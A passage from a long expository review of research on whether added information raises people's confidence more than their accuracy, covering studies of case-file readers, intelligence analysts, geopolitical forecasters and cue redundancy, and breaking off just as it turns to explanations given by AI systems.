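The growth of overconfidence is harder to explain by the difficulty of the questions, because Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues each asked the same questions at every stage. The football fans' accuracy rose slightly, which should have made them less overconfident if only difficulty mattered. Hall and colleagues' basketball fans became less accurate, which alone would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but their confidence also rose. The objection is stronger against the first experiment with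 the diagnosis sheet, where lower accuracy accounts for more than half of the briefed group's extra overconfidence.

Task difficulty may also explain part of the contrary evidence. Peterson and Pitz's volunteers predicted better when they knew more, so the task had become easier. That alone should reduce overprecision. But they also widened their ranges, and their better predictions don't explain why.

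The hard-easy effect also limits how far these results generalise, because none of the studies began with people who were underconfident on easy questions. Extra information might improve such people's calibration.

### Random error in confidence

People don't report their confidence consistently. Given the same evidence, a person may say 65% today and 75% tomorrow. In a research proposal listed in the grant database Grantome, an investigator suggested that this noise alone could produce systematic overconfidence, especially on difficult questions. This is surprising, because one might expect random errors to cancel out.

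Random errors in a judge's feeling don't cancel when she also uses that feeling to choose the answer. Suppose a fan must pick the winner of an evenly matched game, and her feeling about the home team's chances wavers by 10 points either way. If she feels the home team has a 60% chance, she picks it with 60% confidence, and if she feels it has a 40% chance, she picks the visitors with the same confidence. She always reports 60% but is right half the time, so she is overconfident by 10 points. If the home team really has an 80% chance, she picks it either way, and her reports of 70% and 90% average to the correct 80%.

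Noise of a constant size could thus explain why people are overconfident on hard questions, but it can't easily explain why they become more overconfident as they learn more about the same questions. The noise would have to grow to produce that effect. If the fan's wavering grew from 5 points to 15 on evenly matched games, her confidence would rise from 55% to 65% while her accuracy stayed at 50%.

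Something like this may have happened to Slovic's handicappers, whose rankings became less consistent as they received more variables. If a handicapper's impressions of the horses are noisy, the horse he rates highest will tend to be one he has overrated, and the noisier his impressions, the more he will overrate it. Noise may also have contributed to the football result, but it would have led the fans to switch to weaker teams, reducing their accuracy unless the new statistics made up for it.

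Even if noise explains part of the rise, the overconfidence is real. Anyone who relied on the fan's 65% would lose money, whether the fan arrived at it through wishful thinking or random wavering. The noise hypothesis is better understood as an explanation of overconfidence than as a reason to dismiss it.

Suppose instead that the noise affects only the confidence rating a judge writes down, and not her choice of answer. These errors mostly cancel out, except near the bottom of the scale, where they can only push the rating up. In Oskamp's study, they would have inflated the early ratings most, because those were closest to the bottom. Removing them would make the rise in confidence steeper.

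### Answering the same question again

The most serious worry about the football study is that repetition alone may have raised the fans' confidence, since each fan judged the same game five times. The same worry applies to Oskamp's and Slovic's studies.

*Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance* (Paese, 1988) gives some reason to worry that confidence can rise without accuracy. In two experiments, 278 men used baseball statistics to predict the overall performance of 50 to 100 professional players, without being told how accurate they were. They became more confident with practice and effort, while their accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes stayed the same. More relevant information had only a small effect on their confidence, though Paese warned that this part of the study had little power to detect a difference. The experiments show that confidence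 can rise through practice alone, without feedback, but the men judged new players each time, which isn't quite the same as reconsidering one case.

Peterson and Pitz's 1988 experiments give the most direct evidence. People became more confident with more information, especially when the same person made judgments with both small and large amounts. So a design like Oskamp's probably exaggerates the effect compared with giving different amounts to separate groups.

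Repeated questioning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same experiments found that comparison can also lower confidence. When a task looked harder, people became less confident if they had also seen an easier version, but not if they had seen only the hard one. More likely, people find it difficult to judge how much information they have, or how hard a task is, without something to compare it with. When they can compare, they adjust their confidence in the direction they think appropriate.

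Hall and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this problem, because half of the participants saw the team names and half did not. The comparison between the three groups of student diagnosticians also avoids it, since everyone answered equally often. These studies show that added information can inflate confidence even without the effect of repeated answering. But the information they added, a team's name and a short medical briefing, is quite unlike a longer file of the same kind of evidence. The evidence on longer files comes mainly from people who received the file in stages.

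Doctors and detectives usually form a view of a case early and return to it as new facts arrive, so the larger effect in the designs with repeated judgments may be more realistic for them. Someone who receives the whole file at once and makes a single judgment would probably show a smaller rise in confidence than Oskamp's judges did.

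## Does the result hold for intelligence analysts?

Intelligence analysts, like doctors and detectives, return to the same case as new reports arrive. Richards Heuer argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in 1979 that analysts, too, gain confidence but not accuracy from the additional information. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reprinted his article in 1999 as a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

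Heuer claims that an experienced analyst needs a certain minimum of information to make an informed judgment. Beyond that minimum, more information generally doesn't improve the estimate, but it makes the analyst surer, to the point of overconfidence. American agencies were spending heavily on collecting information and comparatively little on improving analysis, and Heuer wanted to argue that some of the money for the costlier collection programmes might be better spent on studying how analysts think.

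### Four types of new information

Heuer didn't think all information was equally useless. He distinguished four types, which are easiest to follow in terms of horse racing:

| New information | Example | Effect on accuracy, according to Heuer |
|---|---|---|
| More detail on a factor already considered | A fuller account of the horse's last race | Negligible |
| A factor not yet considered | The jockey's record | Usually negligible |
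| A new value for a factor already considered | The horse will carry 106 pounds, not 110 | Real, if the factor is critical |
| Which factors matter most and how they interact | Weight matters more than recent form | Real, because it changes how the analyst reads everything else |

He believed that the first two types make up most of what analysts read. They raise confidence because so much material seems to support the conclusion.

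The scheme is sensible but hard to use in advance, because an analyst deciding whether to read another report can't tell which row it belongs in until she has read it. A report of a planned coup may introduce a factor that nobody had considered, which ought to put it in the second row, but Heuer moves it to the third or fourth because it would have a major impact. In his summary, the second type covers only factors with no significant influence on the judgment, which by definition can't affect accuracy.

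Analysts are sometimes right to grow more confident after reading more detail. An analyst has some reason for extra confidence when an independent source could have contradicted her but agrees with her, and none when a source merely repeats what she had already taken into account.

Heuer also distinguished two kinds of analysis. In data-driven analysis, such as judging whether a military division is ready for combat, analysts largely agree on what to look at and how to combine it. If their procedure is sound, accuracy depends on having complete and correct data, so more data can improve it a good deal.

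Conceptually driven analysis has no agreed procedure. To explain a political crisis abroad, an analyst relies on a mental model, a largely unspoken set of beliefs about how events in that country normally unfold. If the model is wrong, more reports may not help, because she will use the same model to interpret them. Heuer classifies this work as conceptually driven rather than data-driven, even when the analyst spends all day reading news wires and embassy cables.

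He therefore rejected the "mosaic theory", on which analysts collect small pieces until a picture emerges. He thought that they usually form a picture first and then choose pieces to fit it. He preferred to compare analysis to medical diagnosis, where a doctor looks for evidence that will decide between possible illnesses. He cited research in which medical students who stressed thorough collection of information made less accurate diagnoses than average. (That is weak evidence against thoroughness, since students who find diagnosis difficult may feel a greater need to collect.)

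### What Heuer's evidence was

Heuer's chapter contains no experiment on intelligence analysts. He states his main findings as facts about "analysts", but he compares confidence with accuracy only for Slovic's handicappers and Oskamp's readers of the Kidd file. He calls all 32 of those readers psychologists, although only 8 were.

The only analysts in Heuer's evidence were stock market analysts. They predicted the long-term gains of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the facts about each company. Formulas fitted to such predictions describe experts' methods better than the experts do, and Heuer concluded that people rely on fewer factors than they think. This would help explain why extra facts don't improve a judgment, but the stock market study didn't test whether they do.

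Heuer acknowledged some of these limits. He warned readers not to take the findings at face value, because more information sometimes makes analysis more accurate, and contradictory information can make an analyst less confident. In his preface, he says he selected the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts and expects some psychologists to complain of oversimplification. His argument is best read as a hypothesis about analysts that others have since tested only in part.

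### How well calibrated are analysts?

Researchers have mostly measured analysts' calibration at a single point rather than as a case file grows. The earliest result comes from a 1975 study of American analysts who forecast military events. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports that the study found a "small but consistent bias towards overconfidence".

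In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) suspected something worse, that analysts have a lasting illusion of their own accuracy. They cited Tsai and colleagues' football study as part of the evidence. They examined ten published documents on subjects such as Iran, Sudan and terrorism. Two were American National Intelligence Estimates, and eight came from the private publishers Jane's and Stratfor.

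These documents express uncertainty in words, so Lehner and colleagues had readers translate each forecast into a probability. For example, one forecast implied that outside powers would probably not be a major cause of violence in Iraq, and five readers gave this a 70% to 85% chance. Experts who hadn't seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. Of 34 events that readers put at about 80%, 28 occurred, as did 7 of 15 that they put at about 60%.

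Across all 144 events, the forecasts were reasonably calibrated and only slightly overconfident, and Lehner and colleagues accepted that this contradicted their hypothesis. However, the probabilities came from readers rather than from the analysts themselves, and two National Intelligence Estimates are a very small sample of official work.

Canadian analysts, by contrast, were underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts had given these forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would launch a war within six months. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but the analysts' mean confidence was nearly 8 percentage points below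 their accuracy.

The hard-easy effect can't easily explain this, because the Canadians were more underconfident on hard forecasts (by about 11 points for the typical forecast) than on easy ones (about 4 points). Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence again in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which covered 2,013 forecasts worded with terms such as "likely". They again found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

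Mandel and Barnes think that analysts are cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. This fits the finding that the analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policy. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, compared early results from the Canadian analysts with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political experts, who were much less well calibrated. Arkes and Kajdasz also point to review by colleagues and superiors, and add that the Canadians had been thinking about their questions for a long time, while Tetlock's experts answered on the spot.

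If review by managers explains the caution, the Canadian figures reflect the office's confidence more than the individual analyst's. Managers discussed the forecasts with the analysts and had the final say, so an analyst may have felt surer than the number in the report. But review can't be the whole explanation. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities, with no manager involved, and expected them to be overconfident. The analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions, although their 90% ranges were far too narrow, as most people's are.

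People in related professions can be badly overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from NATO members and partner countries, some of whom worked for intelligence agencies. They estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time.

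Friedman's officials, who answered quickly and without a file, were far too confident, whereas the Canadian analysts, who had extensive files and time to study them, weren't confident enough. This suggests that rich information doesn't inevitably produce overconfidence. But the two groups also faced different questions and different amounts of scrutiny, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of information.

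A single measurement also can't show how confidence changed as the file grew. The Canadian analysts may have started out even more underconfident, then gained more confidence than accuracy as they read.

What analysts should be told depends on whether they tend to be overconfident or underconfident. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticize analysts' training for drawing attention to overconfidence and virtually ignoring underconfidence. If analysts are already too cautious, warning them that more information will make them overconfident could push them to hedge forecasts that they have good reason to make firmly.

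### Has anyone varied how much analysts know?

No published experiment on intelligence analysts appears to test Heuer's claim directly. That would require giving analysts a file in stages and measuring both their confidence and their accuracy at each stage.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, came closest to testing this result. They gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would most likely take and how sure they were. The analysts then reconsidered three times as new reports arrived, some supporting their first answer and some contradicting it. Their confidence started high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised contradictory reports as such but gave them less weight, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

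In their summary of the results, Tolcott and colleagues don't report how often the analysts were right. But analysts who chose different routes couldn't all have been right, and mixed evidence is a poor reason for all of them to become more confident. The experiment therefore supports Heuer better than anything in his own chapter. As in Oskamp's study, though, the analysts answered the same question several times, and repetition alone may have caused some of the rise in confidence.

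There is also weak evidence that reading intelligence reports can improve accuracy. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* concerns people who made their own forecasts, read intelligence reports on the same questions and then forecast again. Their first forecasts were about as accurate as those of a prediction market run within the intelligence agencies, and their second were marginally more accurate. This comparison measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether confidence rose more than accuracy did.

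### A three-year forecasting tournament

The strongest evidence that confidence and accuracy can rise together comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored to improve geopolitical forecasting. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Forecasters gave every possible outcome a probability, and Moore and colleagues took the highest as the forecaster's confidence.

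On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% accurate, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%.) Mean confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month to 76.4% in the last month of the third year, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. The questions changed over that time, so Moore and colleagues also followed each question from its opening to its close. Confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, with a small, steady gap between them. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, gained about 20 points of confidence and 2 of accuracy.

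The forecasters did worst when they were most confident. Outcomes they called certain happened only 84% of the time, while those they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened, so the most confident mistakes tended to come when people had the least information.

Moore and colleagues had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not:

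| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

(Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the first two columns.) The hour-long training took place before anyone made a forecast. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short test with feedback. Among people who worked alone, the training roughly halved overconfidence, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year.

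About two-thirds of the improvement from tournament training came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy, so the benefit depends partly on whether people start out overconfident. Kelly and Mandel gave their 70 analysts a commercial course of three to four hours, which made the analysts less confident on both tasks. Their ranges improved, but their true-or-false answers became even more underconfident. The people helped by tournament training were somewhat overconfident to begin with, so it might not help analysts like the Canadians.

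### Why the tournament differs from a case file

The tournament gave people a reason to report their confidence honestly. Moore and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. In its simplest form, for an event that either happens (1) or doesn't (0), a person who believes the chance is 80% and reports a probability $p$ expects a score of

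$$0.8(1-p)^2 + 0.2p^2.$$

The expected score is lowest when $p$ is 0.8, at 0.16. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.20. Forecasters also received regular feedback on their scores and saw their names on a leaderboard.

It isn't clear how much the feedback helped. The forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Moore and colleagues suspect scoring and feedback were important, but say they can't explain why even people who worked alone without training did so well.

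Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer. The average person answered 65 of the 344, and the rules discouraged people from answering unless they thought they could beat the typical forecaster. They could then leave a forecast alone until they learned something that justified changing it, whereas Oskamp's judges had to reconsider every question at every stage, whether or not the new pages had helped.

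Perhaps the biggest difference is that the passage of time was informative. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given week, and the question closes in ten weeks. At first, the chance that it won't happen is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If nine weeks pass without it, the chance is 95%. A forecaster who tracked only the time left could become both much surer and much more accurate. In Heuer's scheme, this is a new value for a critical factor, the kind of information he expected to help. The facts in a patient's life history or a racing chart don't become much more informative as the judge waits.

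Most of the forecasters were also not intelligence analysts. Moore and colleagues recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and describe them as educated citizens who kept up with the news. Most spent several hours a week on the task for a small payment. Analysts share some of the forecasters' advantages, since they follow events as they unfold and watch deadlines pass. But analysts rarely receive scores showing how often their forecasts come true.

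## Why does added information raise confidence more than accuracy?

The later facts in a racing chart or a life history tend to overlap with the earlier ones, unlike the news that reached the tournament forecasters. Simple mathematics shows how quickly overlapping facts stop improving a prediction. It is harder to explain why readers keep becoming more confident. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, and the evidence supports some better than others.

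### Why accuracy levels off

Suppose a handicapper predicts how fast horses will run from $n$ cues, such as each horse's last finishing position and its share of past wins. Each cue has a correlation of $v$ with speed, and each pair of cues has a correlation of $r$. The best correlation with speed that she can reach by weighting the cues and adding them up is

$$R = v\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

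In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu credit this formula to Robin Hogarth, who used it in 1978 to work out how many experts to consult. The same mathematics applies to cues.

The formula comes from putting speed and every cue on a scale with a variance of 1, then adding up the cues. The total has a covariance of $nv$ with speed, because each cue contributes $v$. Its variance is $n + n(n-1)r$, because each cue contributes 1 and its overlap with each of the others contributes $r$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives $R$. The cues are all equally useful here, so unequal weights couldn't do better.

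If the cues don't overlap, $r$ is 0 and $R$ equals $v\sqrt{n}$, which grows with every cue. If they do overlap, $R$ cannot exceed $v/\sqrt{r}$, however many cues she collects.

The table shows illustrative results, not data from any study, for weak cues that overlap a good deal ($v = 0.15$ and $r = 0.5$). A "right call" means correctly predicting whether a horse will be faster or slower than average. The figures for right calls assume that speeds and predictions follow a bell curve.

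| Cues | Best correlation | Right calls | Correlation if the cues were independent | Right calls if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 56.2% | 0.34 | 60.9% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 56.5% | 0.47 | 65.7% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 56.6% | 0.67 | 73.4% |
| 40 | 0.21 | 56.7% | 0.95 | 89.8% |

With 40 cues instead of five, her accuracy rises by half a percentage point. If she mistakenly treats the cues as independent, she will expect it to rise by 29 points. Few people can be making such an extreme mistake, since the confidence of Slovic's handicappers rose by only about 11 points over the same range. But even a mild version of the mistake would make confidence grow faster than accuracy.

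Another measure of the overlap is the number of independent cues that would be equally useful, which is $n/(1+(n-1)r)$. By this measure, the 40 cues in the table are as useful as fewer than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* shows more generally that when sources of information depend on one another, the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

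More information can still improve accuracy, especially when it doesn't overlap with what the expert already knows. If the handicapper has five of the overlapping cues and learns one fact that is as predictive as each of them but independent of them all, the best correlation she can achieve rises from 0.19 to $\sqrt{0.0375 + 0.0225}$, or about 0.24. This is a larger gain than she would get from 35 more overlapping cues.

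### Inconsistent judgments

The handicapper in the table uses her cues perfectly, but real judges don't. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, so called because the judge sees the outcome only through the cues, separates the information in the cues from the judge's use of it. In a similar model, Broomell and Budescu treat each judgment as a weighted sum of the cues plus random error, which arises when the judge misreads a cue or combines the cues badly.

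A judge's consistency is the correlation between her actual judgments and the ones her own rule would produce without the random error. If her rule is the best one available, then

$$\text{achieved correlation} = R \times \text{consistency}.$$

If she also weights the cues wrongly, she does worse than this. Researchers can estimate consistency by having a judge rate the same cases twice. If her consistency is 0.9, her two sets of ratings should correlate at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

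Suppose, again with invented figures, that the handicapper's consistency falls from 0.9 with five cues to 0.8 with 40 because she finds it harder to treat so many cues the same way each time. Her achieved correlation then falls from 0.174 to 0.168, even though the 40 cues contain slightly more information. Slovic's handicappers did become less consistent with more variables, so their flat accuracy isn't surprising.

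### Facts that agree with one another

Overlap between cues limits accuracy but can raise confidence. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked about 130 people to predict students' college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair, such as creative thinking and symbolic ability, were highly correlated and those in the other pair were uncorrelated.

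People should have trusted the uncorrelated pair more. If each test correlated 0.3 with grades, for example, two uncorrelated tests together would correlate 0.42 with grades, while two tests that correlated 0.8 with each other would reach only 0.32. But people were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, whether they predicted high grades or low ones.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people feel confident when a prediction closely resembles the evidence, and that consistent evidence makes the resemblance clearer. For example, people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting confidence in unreliable judgments the "illusion of validity".

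This experiment is the most direct evidence that people mistake repetition for support. But it involved only two scores at a time, so it doesn't show what happens as a case file grows. Added facts can conflict as well as agree, so the illusion of validity can explain rising confidence only if they mostly agree, as redundant facts tend to.

People may remain overconfident even when they know how unreliable their judgments are. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced Israeli officers who observed candidates for officer training over several days and then predicted the candidates' final grades. The officers knew from research that such predictions correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results, so they should have kept most of their predictions close to the average. But in more than 200 cases, their predictions were about as spread out as the real grades, except that they predicted too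 few failures.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) argue in *Confidence in Judgment* that experience often fails to correct such mistakes, because people seldom look for evidence against their own judgment and because the outcomes they see depend on what they chose to do. Suppose a manager hires the applicants she rates highest, and 80% of all applicants would do the job well. Even if her ratings are worthless, 80% of the people she hires will succeed. She will never learn how the others would have done, so she may reasonably feel that she is good at hiring.

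This helps explain why experts start out confident and stay confident, but not why their confidence grows as they read about a single case. Oskamp's judges saw no outcomes between stages of the Kidd file.

### How strong the evidence is and how much it is worth

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes experiments he ran with Dale Griffin on the strength and weight of evidence. They proposed that people attend mainly to strength, meaning how extreme the evidence is, and too little to weight, meaning how reliable it is. For example, a glowing letter of reference is strong evidence for an applicant, but it deserves little weight if the writer barely knows her. If so, people should be overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when a lot of evidence leans only slightly one way.

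Tversky and Griffin asked 16 students to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without telling them which side. The students saw the results of several sets of spins and estimated the chance that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student.

Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The correct probability therefore depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. With three more heads than tails, the odds are $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77% whether the coin was spun three times or 17 times.

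| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were slightly overconfident after a few spins that all came up heads, and badly underconfident after many spins with a modest majority of heads. The proportion of heads affected their estimates nearly six times as much as the number of spins, though the two should have counted equally.

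These results don't fit easily with Oskamp's, because the students' confidence rose too little when they had three times as much evidence. When they saw six heads and three tails instead of two heads and one tail, the proportion of heads stayed the same but the correct probability rose from 60% to 77%. Their median estimate rose only from 63% to about 67%.

When later facts in a case file largely repeat earlier ones, they should hardly raise a judge's confidence, unlike further spins of a coin, which are independent of one another. But people who neglect the weight of evidence should barely react to how much of it there is. Neglecting weight can explain why a judge is too confident in a short, vivid file, but it can't alone explain why her confidence rises as she reads more. For that to happen, the later facts must also make the evidence look more one-sided.

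In another of Tversky and Griffin's experiments, knowing more about someone improved accuracy much more than confidence. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted both their own choices and the stranger's in a series of games where players could cooperate with a partner or exploit him. They were 84% confident about themselves and 83% confident about the stranger, but were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% about the stranger. The students could also make their predictions about themselves come true, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

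### Overrating one's own use of information

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that keep them from using extra information well. A football fan with 30 statistics may combine only a few of them but feel as confident as if he had used them all.

This fits Heuer's point that people rely on fewer factors than they think. According to *Digital Identity*, a study of how people choose hosts on home-rental sites, people can't accurately use more than two or three cues at a time. In its first experiment, people who relied on three items of information they had picked themselves rated hosts much like people who saw all seven. Those who saw all seven may have been unable to use more than three, or those who picked three may have picked the ones that mattered most to them.

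Limited attention can't be the whole explanation, because overlapping cues would add little even for a judge with unlimited attention. In the handicapper's example, a computer that made perfect use of all 40 cues would gain only half a percentage point over one that used five. A judge who fails to use the other 35 therefore loses little, and her mistake is to expect more from them. An experiment could separate this mistake from the effects of limited attention by giving fans the prediction of a formula that already combines all the statistics. If their confidence still rose too much as the formula took in more statistics, limited attention would not be the cause.

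People also overestimate how much information they will use before reaching a conclusion. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, showed people paintings in a single style, one at a time, and asked them to say when they knew whether they liked it. On average, they decided after 3.5 paintings. Other people, who had seen small images of all the paintings and one at full size, predicted that they would need about 16. The people who viewed the paintings one by one had to look at all 40, so they could not finish early by deciding quickly.

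Klein and O'Brien also tested a task with right answers, in which people guessed the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the two candidates and earned ten cents for each correct guess. Those who saw each pair for five seconds did no better than those who saw it for one second, and all the groups got about 15 right. When the researchers let another group choose how long to look, 60% paid part of their winnings for extra seconds that didn't help. People in this group took home $1.26 on average, compared with at least $1.47 in the groups that had no choice.

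If people overestimate how much they will use further information, they may also overestimate how much a long file influenced their answer. But Klein and O'Brien didn't measure confidence, and one of their results suggests otherwise. They sent 113 people a funny video and a quotation every morning for five days. After the first day, people predicted how much each later day would contribute to their opinion of the service. Once those days had passed, they rated the contributions as smaller than they had predicted. So people can partly recognise that later information added little, at least when asked about each piece separately.

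### Rules that nobody has tested

People may feel confident as soon as they can think of a rule for answering, whether or not the rule works. Fischhoff and Slovic came to suspect this after an experiment in which some volunteers answered the test questions without studying any examples. On handwriting, ulcers, horse races and children's drawings, these volunteers' mean confidence was between 62% and 65%, while their accuracy ranged from 40% on the races, where a guess would be right a third of the time, to 57% on the handwriting. Volunteers who had studied unlabelled examples were about as confident.

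A rule can be as flimsy as the idea that a "rugal pattern" in an ulcer sounds malignant. People may then test the rule in a circular way. For example, someone might pick out the handwriting samples that look American to her, notice what they have in common, and take this as evidence that the shared features distinguish American handwriting.

One of the two researchers had taken a local brokerage's course in reading charts, and after eight sessions and 83 cues the instructor still had many more to teach. Having so many cues makes it easier to find a rule that fits. If confidence came from finding rules, it might therefore rise with the number of cues even when the cues were worthless.

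One of Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments roughly tests this. Volunteers studied how several voting precincts had leaned in past elections, then used a poll of the same precincts to predict the next winner. The researchers had generated all the results at random, so nobody could expect to be right more than half the time. The median volunteer in each group nevertheless gave odds between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1 on being right, or 67% to 83% confidence.

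Some volunteers saw results from eight precincts and others from 20, each over four past elections. The chance that at least one precinct backed the winner every time by luck alone is 40% with eight precincts and 72% with 20. Yet among volunteers who knew the past winners, the median odds they gave their predictions were 2 to 1 in both groups. Among those who didn't know the winners, the odds were lower with 20 precincts (2.5 to 1) than with eight (5 to 1). Each person made only one prediction, so this isn't strong evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that more cues raise confidence by making rules easier to find.

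### Later facts read in the light of a first impression

A judge who forms a view early may read later information as support for it. Oskamp's judges changed fewer answers at each stage, and Tolcott and colleagues' Army analysts tended to grow surer of whichever enemy route they had first chosen. *The Role of Students' Beliefs When Critically Reasoning From Multiple Contradictory Sources* found that most students selected information related to their own beliefs instead of weighing the evidence. Students who relied only on their beliefs scored worst and wrote the longest answers, though they used the fewest sources. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to reason this way, so weaker students may have been more likely to do it.

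A judge can make this mistake without distorting any fact, by considering how well each fact fits her answer but not how well it fits the alternatives. Tversky and Griffin give the example of trying to find out whether someone is an extrovert by asking what she would do to liven up a party. Almost any sensible reply will sound extroverted, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A long case history contains many facts that would fit several answers in this way.

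Tversky and Griffin tested whether people neglect the alternatives by showing 50 students the results of 12 spins of a coin, nine of which were heads. The students estimated the chance that this was a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72%, and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99.8%, but the median answer was 80%.

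The students thus paid little attention to the alternative. This made them very underconfident when the evidence ruled it out, but overconfident by at most five points when the evidence fitted both coins. Ignoring alternatives may do more harm in a case history, where a reader can also choose which facts to dwell on.

### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a new fact conflicts with earlier ones, or is independent of them rather than redundant.

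| What confidence mainly depends on | Effect of a contradictory fact | Effect of an independent fact, compared with a redundant one |
|---|---|---|
| How much the judge has read | Confidence rises | The same rise |
| How well the facts agree | Confidence falls | A smaller rise, since independent facts clash more often |
| How far the evidence leans one way on balance | Confidence falls | Little difference |
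| How well the facts fit a first impression | Confidence falls a little, or even rises | Little difference |

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. Some read three arguments for each option and one neutral fact. Others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one option.

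People who had read only one side rated their confidence that their recommendation was the best one at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who had read both sides. When half of the people in the one-sided groups then read the opposing arguments, their confidence fell from 71 to 67. If confidence grew with the amount of information alone, it would have risen. There was no correct recommendation, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

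In Gehlbach and colleagues' study, people who later read the opposing arguments recommended a merger about as often as those who had seen both sides from the start. The researchers had expected first impressions to be harder to shift. The Army analysts behaved differently, perhaps because they could focus on the reports that supported their views and dismiss the others as enemy deception. People reading about a school's water supply couldn't dismiss opposing arguments that way.

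Even irrelevant facts can lower confidence if they don't fit a person's answer. Tversky and Griffin cite an experiment in which people became less confident that a man was a child abuser after learning that he managed a hardware store. In another, people judged whether a box contained more white beads than red ones. They became less sure that white was in the majority after drawing two blue beads, which were equally likely whichever color was more common.

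Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with aptitude tests provides the clearest comparison of redundant and independent cues, and people were more confident with the redundant ones. This suggests that confidence comes from agreement between facts rather than the amount of information. But anyone can keep two test scores in mind, so the experiment doesn't show whether people overrate their use of 30 or 40 cues. It also doesn't rule out that more facts raise confidence further when they agree. In a case file, amount and agreement usually increase together, because redundant facts make the file longer and rarely contradict what is already there.

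Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues changed only the amount of information, so we can't tell from their results how much of the rise in confidence came from having more facts and how much from finding that the facts agreed. Researchers could separate these effects by giving different groups short and long files, making the facts redundant in some files and independent in others, and controlling how many facts conflict.

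## Do explanations from AI systems raise confidence without accuracy?

AI systems often give an explanation along with an answer. Like the later pages about Kidd or the later columns of a racing chart, the explanation gives people more to read about the same question, and it could make them more confident without making them more accurate. Experiments on AI advice have found this in some tasks but not in others. In most of these experiments, unlike in Oskamp's and Slovic's studies, much of what people read was wrong.

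### Puzzles in three stages

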